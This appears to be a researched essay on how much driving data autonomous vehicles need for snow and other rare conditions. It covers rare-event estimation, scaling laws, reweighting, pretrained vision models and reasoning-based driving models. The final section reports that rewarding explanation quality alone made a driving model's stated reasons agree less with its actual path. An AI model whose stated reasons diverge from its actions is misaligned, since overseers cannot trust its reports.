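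A developer that wants more driving data from snowstorms has to wait for them to happen. Waymo brought test cars to Denver in September 2025, partly to practise in winter weather, but the city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. Metzger reports in *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?* that about a dozen cars had spent five months there by early March and had encountered hardly any snow. Waymo said in Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet, and that data from snowier cities would prepare all its cars for harsher conditions.

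Statistically, that is a good reply. If a city averages one blizzard a winter and storms arrive independently, it will have none in 37 per cent of winters. For ten such cities with unrelated weather, the chance that none has a blizzard in a given winter is about 1 in 22,000. Real cities share weather patterns, so the chance is higher, but spreading the cars out still helps a great deal. However, data from other cities lacks what is particular to Denver, such as which streets the city ploughs and how its drivers behave on the unploughed ones.

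### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Even a developer with many storms on record would want to know how much is still missing. There is a simple way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Sort N observations into kinds and count the kinds that occur exactly once, n₁. The chance that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen is roughly

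n₁ / N.

Suppose a fleet logs 200 occasions when snow forced a safety driver to take over. Most are familiar, such as a blocked camera or a hidden lane. Twelve kinds occur only once each, including a sheet of snow sliding off a lorry's roof onto the bonnet. The estimate is that 12/200, or about 6 per cent, of future takeovers will be of a kind that isn't in the log.

This works because each of the 200 occasions can be removed from the log, treated as a new one, and compared with the other 199. Its kind is missing from those 199 if it occurs only once in the full log. That is true of 12 of the 200 occasions, or 6 per cent.

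The estimate needs independent observations. If the fleet counted video frames instead of occasions, the lorry would appear in dozens of frames, so no kind would occur exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero. The estimate also depends on how kinds are defined, and finer categories make it higher. It covers how often new kinds will appear but not how dangerous they will be.

How quickly new kinds of event stop appearing depends on how many rare kinds there are and how often each occurs. If there were just 100 kinds, all equally common, the chance that the next event would be of a new kind after 1,000 observations would be only 0.004 per cent. The table gives the expected results if instead the number of kinds is unlimited, and the second most common is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth, and so on.

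| Events observed | Kinds seen | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next event is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 138 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 437 | 218 | 0.2% |

Ten times as much driving cuts the chance of encountering a new kind of situation only by a factor of about three. The list of known kinds keeps growing, and at every stage the fleet has encountered half of them only once, which is hardly enough for training.

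### The heavy tail and the curse of rarity

Developers often drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that if surprises have a heavy tail, repeating this cycle may never make the system acceptably safe.

Imagine two cities in which a car meets a surprise every 10,000 km. The first city has ten kinds of surprise, all equally common. The developer can expect to meet all ten within about 300,000 km, and if each fix works, the surprises stop. The second city has 100,000 kinds, also equally common. Ten fixes there remove only 0.01 per cent of the problem, and meeting every kind would take about 12 billion km. The rate of surprises is the same in both cities at first, so the difference shows only later, when fixes in the second city barely lower it.

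Koopman concludes that a car must notice when it faces something it wasn't trained for, and must stay safe when that happens. He doesn't prove that real roads resemble the second city. Nobody has published a count of snow-related surprises that would settle whether they do, although a large operator could make the Good–Turing estimate from its own logs.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng describe a different difficulty in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Koopman is concerned with the number of kinds. Liu and Feng are concerned with what happens even to a single kind when safety-critical events are so rare that nearly all the data says nothing about them. A network learns by averaging small corrections over many examples. If only a fraction p of the clips bear on the rare event, and a developer draws n clips at random, the relative error in the average correction for that event is about

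1 / √(np).

Suppose one clip in 100,000 shows a car ahead spinning on ice. To reduce the error to 10 per cent, the expected number of such clips (np) has to be 100, so the developer needs 10 million clips in total. At 20 seconds each, that is over 55,000 hours, nearly seven times NVIDIA's largest set, and almost all of it would be irrelevant. The same problem affects other dangerous events. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) note in *All You Need for Object Detection* that real driving datasets rarely capture near-collisions or pedestrians crossing in poor light.

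According to the formula, if the developer could find the relevant clips first, 100 of them would give the same accuracy as the 10 million. Liu and Feng propose three approaches, which are to train on data rich in rare events, to build models that generalise and reason better, and to make dangerous events less frequent. For a blizzard, the last could mean driving more slowly or staying parked.

### Learning the parts and looking for the rest

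Training may need far less data than a count of every possible situation suggests. Six snow conditions, ten types of road, 20 kinds of road user and five levels of light make 41 parts but 6,000 combinations. At 100 examples for each combination, a model would need 600,000 clips. If it can learn the parts separately and recombine them, 2,000 clips could be enough to show each kind of road user 100 times, and the same clips could cover the other parts because every clip shows one of each sort. People seem to learn this way. For example, a driver who has never met an ambulance in a snowstorm still knows to pull over, and to do so gently because of the snow.

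A car also doesn't need a separate response to every surprise. Braking for any solid object in the lane works for a mattress, a fallen branch or a horse and buggy, even if the software can't identify it. A few responses may cover a very long list of situations, in which case most of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise would not need their own fix.

This reasoning works less well where snow changes the other parts. A pedestrian forced into the road by a snowbank behaves differently from any pedestrian in the summer data, so a model can't learn to handle this case by adding snow to what it has already learned. The short list of responses has a similar weakness. Braking is a good response to most surprises on a dry road, but on ice it can start a skid, and a car that stops in a whiteout may be hit from behind. Testing is needed to determine how well a trained network recombines what it has learned.

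Researchers already target rare conditions rather than collecting data at random. *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes See Through Fog, a dataset whose makers drove over 10,000 km in northern Europe to find different kinds of bad weather. The nuScenes team picked its 1,000 scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, favoring things like ambulances, construction sites and jaywalkers.

A company with many cars on the road can automate the search. It can have each car save a clip when the air is below freezing and the wipers are running fast, when the traction control activates, or when the human driver does something very different from what the model would have done. The last trigger is especially useful because nobody has to foresee the situation. The company can then search the stored clips with a trained classifier.

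A search like this can be worthwhile even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows heavy snow, and a classifier finds 90 per cent of those clips but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million clips it picks about 10,900, of which 900 are right. This raises the share of clips with heavy snow from 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent, and people can check the selected clips by hand. Real classifiers may do worse. The one Yu and colleagues trained to tag weather and scenes in BDD100K was right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time on average, though that was in 2018.

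A large enough fleet can cover many miles in even very rare conditions. At the rate Tesla claims, its fleet drives about 206 million miles a day. If only one mile in 100,000 were in a blizzard, the fleet would cover some 750,000 blizzard miles a year. The people driving those cars go out in weather that would keep a robotaxi in its depot. A robotaxi company that suspends service in heavy snow gets data from those conditions only if it sends out test cars.

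Kurup and Bos think that including bad-weather data matters more than the size of a dataset. They infer this from experiments in which models trained on large clear-weather datasets failed in artificial rain and snow. The experiments show that a large amount of clear-weather data can't replace snow data, but they leave open how much snow data is enough.

But targeting can't increase the number of storms. With 13 blizzards a winter in the contiguous United States, a fleet that recorded every one would have about 65 after five years. Each storm would cover many towns and roads, so the recordings would vary far more than CADC's three days. To get more storms in the same time, the developer would also have to collect in other countries.

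## How does driving error fall as training data grows?

A driving model's error usually falls as its training data grows, but each further gain takes more data than the one before. Researchers often describe this with a power law:

error = a·X^(−b)

In the power law error = aX^(−b), X is the amount of training data, a sets the level of the error, and the exponent b sets how fast the error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−b), whatever the starting amount. With b = 0.5, each doubling removes 29 per cent of the error, and with b = 0.1 only 7 per cent. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line with a slope of −b. To estimate b, researchers train the same model on datasets of several sizes and fit a line to the results on such a graph.

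Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this with about 4 million demonstrations, or some 30,000 hours of driving. The team, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several academic institutions, trained an end-to-end model with cameras and lidar on sets ranging from 10,000 demonstrations to the full 4 million. They compared the six-second paths it planned with the paths that human drivers took. The average distance between the two followed

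Y = 0.6833·X^(−0.188)

where Y is the normalised error and X the number of demonstrations. At that exponent, doubling the data cuts the error by about 12 per cent, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

One explanation for such a small exponent is the long tail of rare situations. Suppose the kth most common kind of situation occurs with frequency proportional to k^(−α), and a model can handle any kind it has seen. After X examples, it has seen roughly the X^(1/α) most common kinds. The unseen kinds make up a share of driving proportional to X^(−(α−1)/α), so the exponent b is (α − 1)/α. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives this relationship and reports measured exponents within 0.03 of the predictions for α from 1.3 to 2.1.

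In the earlier example of a fleet logging surprises, α was 2, so b was 0.5. An exponent of 0.188 would correspond to an α of 1.23, a much heavier tail. This figure is only suggestive, because some path error has nothing to do with unfamiliar situations. For example, two good drivers may take different paths through the same junction.

### Where the curve flattens

A pure power law implies that enough data would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. If human drivers are partly unpredictable, the error must level off above zero. A more realistic formula is then error = ε + a·X^(−b), where X is the amount of training data and ε is the floor.

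Naumann and colleagues compared four formulas, including these two, on their NVIDIA recordings. They fitted each formula to results from 16 to 512 hours of training data and checked how well it predicted the results at 1,024 and 2,048 hours. The formula with a floor did best overall, although another worked better for turns.

Even the best formulas were usually too optimistic. The team refitted them to the results up to 2,048 hours, then estimated how much data the model would need to match the error it actually reached with 8,192 hours. The estimates were 4,793 hours overall and 2,789 for turns, about 59% and 34% of the actual amount.

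Using all ten dataset sizes, Naumann and colleagues estimated how much more data it would take to improve on the 8,192-hour model. Cutting its error at the end of a three-second path by 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, by 3 per cent 29,000, and by 5 per cent 273,000. Their fitted curve for the error is 0.543 + 1.358·X^(−0.396), where X is hours of training data and the error is scaled to be about 1 at 16 hours. The curve gives 0.581 at 8,192 hours and never falls below 0.543, so on this curve no amount of data would cut that model's error by more than about 7 per cent.

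The predicted benefit of more data therefore depends heavily on the formula. For a tenfold increase beyond 8,192 hours, error would fall by about 4 per cent on Naumann and colleagues' curve, but by 35 per cent on a pure power law with Zheng and colleagues' exponent. The two teams used different models and measured error differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues also had results for only about half a dozen dataset sizes, and a slightly bent line might have fitted them too.

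The floor also depends on how much the model can learn. When Naumann and colleagues replaced their model's 11.2-million-parameter image encoder with one of 24.3 million, the new model needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the old one's error at 8,192 hours. For lane changes, it needed 1,815 hours.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, examines how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. For each of seven computing budgets, they trained models of many sizes, giving the larger ones fewer examples to keep the total computation the same. Within each budget, models of intermediate size did best.

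As the computing budget C grew, the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model would have about 4.3 times as many parameters and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, so they needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving data shows dull behavior such as driving straight, so a model needs a lot of data to learn less common behavior.

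Their results also fitted a power law better with a constant added. They could not tell whether the constant reflected real unpredictability or came from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples or the model's simplified input. The simplified input matters in snow because the model receives the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, not camera images. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, training the planning model on more data cannot correct that error.

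### Does a smaller path error mean better driving?

All these curves measure how closely a model matches recorded data. In closed-loop tests, the evidence is mixed.

Zheng and colleagues built simulations from 100 recorded scenes and scored their models on safety, comfort, traffic rules, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation kept improving with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but their gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They suggest that once a planned path is nearly right, bringing it a few centimetres closer to the human driver's rarely makes the drive safer. They acknowledge that their open-loop and closed-loop tests were not fully matched.

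Naumann and colleagues found an earlier and sharper limit. They tested their models on two simulated highways with little traffic, measuring how far each drove before it left the road. The distance rose until the training set reached 256 hours and then stayed at about 1 km, although open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Larger planning networks and altered training images did not help. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to the way errors compound in imitation learning. Leaving an almost empty highway every kilometre is far from deployable performance, so the plateau may be due more to their deliberately simple model than to a limit on the value of data.

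Baniodeh and colleagues got more hopeful results when they let their models drive in 30-second simulations. The number of failed runs fell as training compute grew, again roughly along a power law with a constant. They suggest that open-loop and closed-loop results diverged in earlier studies because those studies compared models with different designs. That can't explain the two plateaus, since Zheng and Naumann each kept the design fixed while adding data. However, Baniodeh and colleagues enlarged the model along with the data, which the other two teams did not do in their main comparisons.

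Their definition of failure may also have helped. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The two progress conditions reward resemblance to the human, which open-loop tests also measure. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that more data and computing can improve driving in the real world. The closed-loop experiment behind that claim was a simulation, and the researchers caution that it covered too narrow a range of computing to establish a power law.

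Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of planner. Suppose half of human drivers pass a stopped van on the left and half on the right. A point-estimate planner, which is trained to output a single path with the smallest average error, may produce a path down the middle, straight into the van. A diffusion planner learns the whole range of human paths and generates one of them by refining random noise step by step, so it can produce a path that passes on one side.

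In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise similar models with either a point-estimate planner or a diffusion planner on five simulated datasets, each about twice the size of the last. The point-estimate planner was slightly better with little data, but its closed-loop performance improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planner improved steadily up to the largest dataset.

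The other studies fit this pattern fairly well. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as regression towards a mean, and Naumann and colleagues' model outputs one path. Baniodeh and colleagues' model generates 128 possible paths and selects one.

| Study | How the planner produces a path | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Regression towards a mean | Safety gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations |
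| Naumann and colleagues | Single predicted path | No further gain after 256 hours |
| Holtz and colleagues, point estimate | Single predicted path | Gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes |
| Holtz and colleagues, diffusion | Sampled from a learned range | Steady gains up to the largest dataset |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Chosen from 128 samples | Failures kept falling with more computing |

Only Holtz and colleagues isolated the planner, and they did so in the CARLA simulator, so the explanation needs testing on real recordings. Their work also shows that open-loop error can miss large improvements in driving. When they compressed the map of the surroundings that the planner receives, the share of test routes it completed successfully rose from 36 to 57 per cent, while its open-loop error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. They think the planner had been relying on irrelevant landmarks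 it had memorised.

Summaries of this research can be misleading. Baniodeh and colleagues credit Zheng and colleagues with finding a power law in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but Zheng and colleagues found one only in open loop. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) similarly credits Naumann and colleagues with steady gains in both. The paper itself argues that the law depends on what a model learns to predict, and that a model gains more from additional data when it learns to predict how the scene will unfold as well as the path.

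A model with good average scores can still handle dangerous moments poorly. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained imitation models on up to about 80,000 scenes from Waymo's public data. Closed-loop results levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The team then tested whether a simple classifier could recover the future positions of nearby vehicles from the network's internal activity. More data helped the models ignore distant vehicles, but in near-collisions the information about the dangerous vehicle still appeared too late. When the team corrected the network's internal predictions of vehicle positions, the planned paths became safer.

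### What an average conceals about snow

If snow makes up 5 per cent of the test driving and the model's error there is twice as high as elsewhere, halving the error in snow lowers the average error by just under 5 per cent. Blizzards make up far less of the driving, an estimated 0.07 per cent of hours in the earlier example of a town with one six-hour blizzard a year. If the error in a blizzard is five times the usual level, bringing it down to that level would lower the average by only 0.3 per cent. Naumann and colleagues saw the average fall by 2.6 per cent when they increased the training data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours. The average could therefore improve even while performance in blizzards got worse.

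This effect appears in real data on lane changes, which make up 3 per cent of Naumann and colleagues' recordings. With 8,192 hours of training data, the model's final position was off by an average of 1.54 metres in lane changes and 0.88 metres in lane keeping. The overall average was 0.91 metres, close to the lane-keeping figure. In a separate comparison at 512 hours, adding two side cameras cut the error in turns and lane changes by 4 to 5 per cent but left the overall error about the same.

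The exponent for snow may also differ from the average one. Suppose that snow accounts for 5 per cent of the total error at first, and that error in snow falls with an exponent of 0.1 while the rest falls with an exponent of 0.4. These numbers are invented, but any two different exponents produce the same pattern. The total error at first falls with an exponent of about 0.39. After a 10,000-fold increase in data, snow makes up 45 per cent of the remaining error and the exponent has dropped to 0.26. After a millionfold increase, snow makes up 77 per cent and the exponent is 0.17. A developer who had fitted a straight line to the early results would have expected far too much progress, and could not have predicted the slowdown from those results.

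A separate curve for snow would avoid this problem. The amount of snow data in Naumann and colleagues' sets doubled with each step in size, but they plotted their separate curves by manoeuvre. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted separate curves by city. They modelled the gain from adding n clips as

gain = A·(1 − e^(−n/τ))

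where A is the most that clips from that city can contribute and τ sets how quickly the benefit runs out. Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, Pittsburgh's helped more in the long run, and those from Las Vegas helped least and soon stopped adding much.

The team then added clips one at a time from whichever city offered the largest expected gain. In one experiment, this matched random selection with over 80 per cent fewer clips. But they fitted each two-parameter curve to just two trial runs, which is too few to test whether the formula has the right shape. Choosing the clips that the model was least certain about did worse than choosing at random.

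### Adding examples of the weak cases

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a small amount of well-chosen data could improve a model's driving in rare cases. They sorted their demonstrations into 23 types by traffic conditions and driver behaviour, and picked two types on which the model did badly. Judging by their labels, one involves changing lanes to exit onto a side road, and the other involves joining a main road from a side road. The team added examples of each type while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations.

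| Scenario type | Examples in training | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Zheng and colleagues describe the two steps as doubling and quadrupling the number of examples. The first step actually added 45 per cent for one type and 131 per cent for the other, and it cut the errors by 9.7 and 16.9 per cent respectively. The second step brought the examples to about four times the original number or slightly more. It cut the error by 32.9 per cent for the first type. For the second type, they report a cut of 22.8 per cent, but the errors in the table work out to a cut of nearly 25 per cent.

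These results give exponents of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, slightly higher than the 0.188 for the dataset as a whole. But the first type's error fell by a third with only about 17,000 extra examples, less than 1 per cent of the dataset. If that error had fallen only at the average rate as the whole dataset grew, the same improvement would have taken about 15 million more demonstrations.

This is good evidence that developers should target rare cases, but applying it to snow takes care. Zheng and colleagues measured only open-loop error here, and drivers perform both types of manoeuvre every day in many places. Snow clips come from a limited number of storms, so 17,000 of them may contain much less variety.

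Automated driving systems can also learn from the other drivers they observe. When Baniodeh and colleagues left their own cars' paths out of the training data, the models still learned to predict those paths from the behaviour of surrounding traffic. Ten miles of observing other drivers helped as much as two to three miles of demonstrations by the car's own driver. A test car in a snowstorm could therefore collect useful data from nearby drivers as well as its own, if its sensors can still track the cars around it.

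### Recombining familiar parts

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model can perform a new manoeuvre by combining what it has learned from others. They removed all examples of two of the 23 manoeuvre types from training: steering around an obstacle at highway speed and waiting to turn. The remaining types still included fast driving, steering around obstacles at low speed, turning, and queuing at red lights.

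With 50,000 demonstrations, the model's path error was larger on the two types missing from its training data than on similar types it had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly as the training set grew to 700,000 and then 2 million demonstrations. At 2 million, the model did better on the missing highway manoeuvre than on some types it had trained on. This may be partly because highway paths are easier to predict, but that alone would not explain why the gap shrank with more data. The model seems to have combined parts it learned from other types, though it needed a great deal of ordinary driving data to do so.

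The test covers only two combinations, again in open loop, and in both only the pairing of familiar actions was new. The roads looked like those in the training data, and steering and braking had their usual effect. In snow, the model would also have to recognise the obstacle in an image altered by the weather and allow for less grip while steering around it. Researchers could test this by removing every snowy clip of a car avoiding an obstacle from the training data, keeping the dry avoidance clips and all other snowy clips, and checking whether the model brakes early enough when it controls the car in the missing situation.

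## Do longer training, larger models or broader pretraining help with conditions seen only a few times?

More training can mean running a model over the same recordings more times, giving the rare recordings more weight, or starting from a model already trained on a much larger and more varied collection (broad pretraining). With only a few snow clips, the model soon learns nothing new from extra passes or extra weight. Broad pretraining has the best evidence in real snow, but only for recognising what is in an image. Researchers have tested its value for driving mainly on mixed collections of rare scenes, where snow is at most one part.

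### More passes over the same clips

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clips in clear weather and five in snow, and the model's error on every clip starts at 1. Training reduces the total error, and the snow clips account for only 0.5 per cent of it. In the first passes, nearly every adjustment therefore suits clear roads, and the model improves on the snow clips only where driving in snow resembles driving on a dry road.

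Once the average error on the clear clips has fallen to 0.01, their errors add up to 10, while the errors on the five snow clips still add up to 5 if the model hasn't improved on them. Snow now accounts for a third of the total error, so training starts adjusting the model to fit those clips. A large network can fit five clips exactly in ways that have little to do with snow. It might learn that drivers on packed snow follow the wheel tracks, or that the clip with a red barn on the left ends in a gentle right turn. Both reduce the training error. After 100 passes, the model has processed each snow clip 100 times but has still seen only five stretches of road in snow.

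Developers usually guard against overfitting by stopping training when the error on held-out clips stops falling. This works poorly for a rare condition. If the held-out clips have the same mix of weather as the training clips, only about one in 200 shows snow, so the error on clear-weather clips almost entirely determines when training stops.

Repeating data a few times still helps. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same text helped a language model almost as much as an equal amount of new text. Beyond four passes, the benefit faded.

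Training a network long after it has memorised its examples can sometimes help it generalise. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic. Some networks memorised their examples first and began to get unseen entries right only after about a thousand times as many training steps. But those tables followed an exact rule, and the networks saw a large share of the entries. Five snow clips are consistent with many rules about snow, most of them wrong, and longer training gives the model no new evidence for choosing between them.

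### When memorising helps

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argues that a model may have to memorise single examples to do as well as possible on data with a long tail of rare cases.

Suppose a dataset has n = 100,000 clips, and 2,000 kinds of situation appear in it exactly once. If one of those clips is of a snowplough reversing, the data cannot show whether this was a freak event that will never happen again or the only sample so far of something that happens regularly. If the distribution has a long tail, though, a kind of situation that appeared once will recur on average at a rate of the order of 1/n. Ignoring one such clip would add almost no error, but ignoring all 2,000 could add errors on up to about 2 per cent of future driving. Fitting them all does little harm, because the true freak events seldom recur.

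The argument assumes that a new case resembles the memorised one closely enough for the same answer to work. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Removing the memorised training images reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. But the test images that benefited most from a memorised example tended to look very similar to it, and some were near-duplicates.

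Memorising a few examples is also of limited use in driving because the right action depends on speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car on snow needs four times the distance to stop from 60 km/h as from 30 km/h. A model that memorised where a driver began braking at 30 km/h would brake too late at 60 km/h and could crash, even if the two situations otherwise looked alike.

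### Giving the snow clips more weight

A developer can give five snow clips more influence on training without collecting more. Oversampling shows each clip to the model more often. Importance weighting multiplies the model's error on each clip by a factor, usually the condition's share of expected use divided by its share of the training data. If snow will make up 20 per cent of a car's driving but is only 0.5 per cent of the data, each snow clip gets a weight of 40. Worst-group training sorts the data into groups, such as clear, rain and snow, and repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its error on whichever group has the largest error.

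These weights can have nearly no effect on large networks. If a network fits every clip exactly, the error on each is zero, so multiplying it by 40 changes nothing. *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) reports a similar result for networks trained to tell cats from dogs with one animal weighted more heavily. The weights changed the networks' decisions early on, but the effect faded with longer training. Some techniques that restrain the network, such as a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect.

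Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) report the same problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One of their datasets shows land birds mostly against land and water birds mostly against water, with 56 water birds on land among nearly 4,800 training images. A network could do well on these images by using the background and memorising the exceptions. Worst-group training did little to prevent this when the network could fit every training image. Combined with a strong penalty on large parameters or with early stopping, it raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks.

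In a 2020 follow-up, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa and different colleagues found that larger networks could do better on average but worse on the rarest group, even when that group was given extra weight in training. Discarding common examples until the groups were equal in size worked better. With five snow clips, that would leave only five clear-weather clips, so this method can only help once a developer has a fair amount of snow data.

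Later work is more encouraging. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) showed that balancing the training data could match more elaborate methods. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks that relied on the background to classify birds had still learned to recognise the birds themselves. Retraining only the final layer on a small balanced set was enough to correct them. If a driving model already has features that are useful in snow, a modest number of snow clips might be enough to make it use them.

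These studies used birds, faces and text, so they are only indirect evidence about snow. In a blizzard, error may stay high because slush covers the camera, which no training can fix. Worst-group training would then keep adding weight to those clips, at the expense of conditions in which the model could still improve.

### Pretrained vision models in real snow

Broad pretraining exposes a model to other images, which repeating the same few examples cannot do. DINOv2, a widely used vision model, learned general visual features from 142 million unlabelled images. Developers adapt it to a task using a much smaller labelled set.

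In *SoMA*, Yun, Chae and colleagues (2024) adapted DINOv2 to label every pixel in a street scene as road, car, person and so on. For the adaptation they used only Cityscapes, which has 2,975 clear-weather training images, and they tested the result on ACDC, the Swiss bad-weather dataset. For each class, they divided the overlap between the predicted and correct areas by the total area the two cover together. The score is the average over all classes, with 100 per cent being perfect.

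| Model | Training crop (pixels) | Snow | Night, snow, fog and rain together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGFormer, an older model | 512 | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| SoMA | 512 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Rein, another way of adapting DINOv2 | 1,024 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| DINOv2 with all parameters tuned | 1,024 | 80.3 | 77.7 |
| SoMA | 1,024 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

With the same crop size, SoMA scores nearly 9 points higher than the older model in snow. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Training SoMA on larger crops adds another 2.5 points without any snow data.

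SoMA's method is meant to preserve what DINOv2 already knows. A weight matrix W can be written as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each term is a simple pattern and σ is its strength. When Yun and colleagues deleted the weakest terms from DINOv2, it lost mainly fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. The strongest terms seemed to carry features that many kinds of object share. SoMA therefore freezes those and trains only the 16 weakest terms in each matrix. It also freezes the network's first eight blocks, so it adjusts only about 1.6 per cent of the parameters.

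In snow, though, the simplest method, tuning every parameter, scored 80.3 against SoMA's 79.8. SoMA's overall lead came from night scenes, where it scored 73.2 against 68.9. The good results in snow therefore seem to depend more on a strong pretrained model than on limiting changes to it during adaptation.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) lists SoMA among methods tuned on unlabelled bad-weather images from ACDC. But Yun and colleagues' own results table gives Cityscapes as the only source, so the 78.8 involved no ACDC images in training. The network had almost certainly seen snow anyway, because a pretraining collection of 142 million varied images is likely to include many snowy ones. The result therefore suggests that snow photographs of all kinds can partly replace snowy driving data. It doesn't show that a network can cope with snow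 it has never seen.

Real driving images from bad weather still help. Shapiro and colleagues further tuned the Rein model on ACDC's clear-weather images, and it scored 76.97 on the snow part of ACDC's validation set. Adding the real bad-weather training images raised the score to 82.54, which closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Snow gained more than fog, rain or night. ACDC's training set has only 400 snow images, although the fog, rain and night images may also have contributed.

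A high score on this test does not mean that a system can drive safely in a blizzard. The annotators needed scenes in which most objects were still identifiable, so the score is weak evidence of performance in whiteouts. A pedestrian 50 metres away also covers so few pixels that missing her hardly changes the score.

### Driving models that reason in words

Pretraining on text could help with planning as well as vision. The text used to train a language model includes facts such as that bridges freeze before roads and that children go sledging on hills. A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes in camera images, generates a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then produces a path. The general knowledge from text is intended to help when the driving data contains nothing similar.

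The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) builds on a network that had already learned to answer questions about pictures and videos. NVIDIA trained it on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, then on 700,000 clips with explanations such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". Finally, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations, planned paths that matched them, and safe driving.

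To isolate the effect of the explanations, NVIDIA tuned otherwise similar models on the same clips with and without them. It scored each model on the error of the best of its six proposed paths over six seconds. The explanations cut this error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about an eighth, on hard cases and by about 5 per cent on ordinary scenes. A third model, which named its manoeuvre without giving a reason, had an error of 0.928 metres on the hard cases, so about half of the gain there came from naming the action.

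NVIDIA also let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 points, so that difference may be due to chance.

An outside test was less favourable to the base model. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-R1 collided in 58.8 per cent of simulated rare events, such as complex intersections and encounters with uncommon vehicles. Fine-tuning on extra driving data reduced this to 11.1 per cent or zero, depending on the mixture. The percentages are consistent with only about 18 events, so the exact rates are unreliable. But the large drop suggests that broad pretraining works best as a starting point for further training on driving data.

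Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested several models on rare scenes that include road closures, accidents and bad weather. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, with 7 for the wrong speed and 4 for ignoring the route instruction. The newest Alpamayo model, Alpamayo 2, scored highest at 5.06, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 at 4.69, while the best conventional end-to-end model scored 3.52. These open-loop scores are averaged over all the types of scene, so they don't show how large the advantage is in snow.

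Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better, but one of them, AutoVLA, scored only 3.13. The models also differ in many other ways, including their training data. When the team hid the written reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that produces the path, the model's score rose slightly, to 5.10, so its lead did not come from the reasoning it wrote while driving, at least in this test.

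This is compatible with NVIDIA's result, because learning to write explanations may improve how the network represents a scene, even if the finished model no longer needs the text.

### Does the stated reason steer the car?

An explanation such as "slowing down for ice" is reassuring only if it matches the path. In NVIDIA's own experiments, rewarding only the quality of the explanations raised their grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85.

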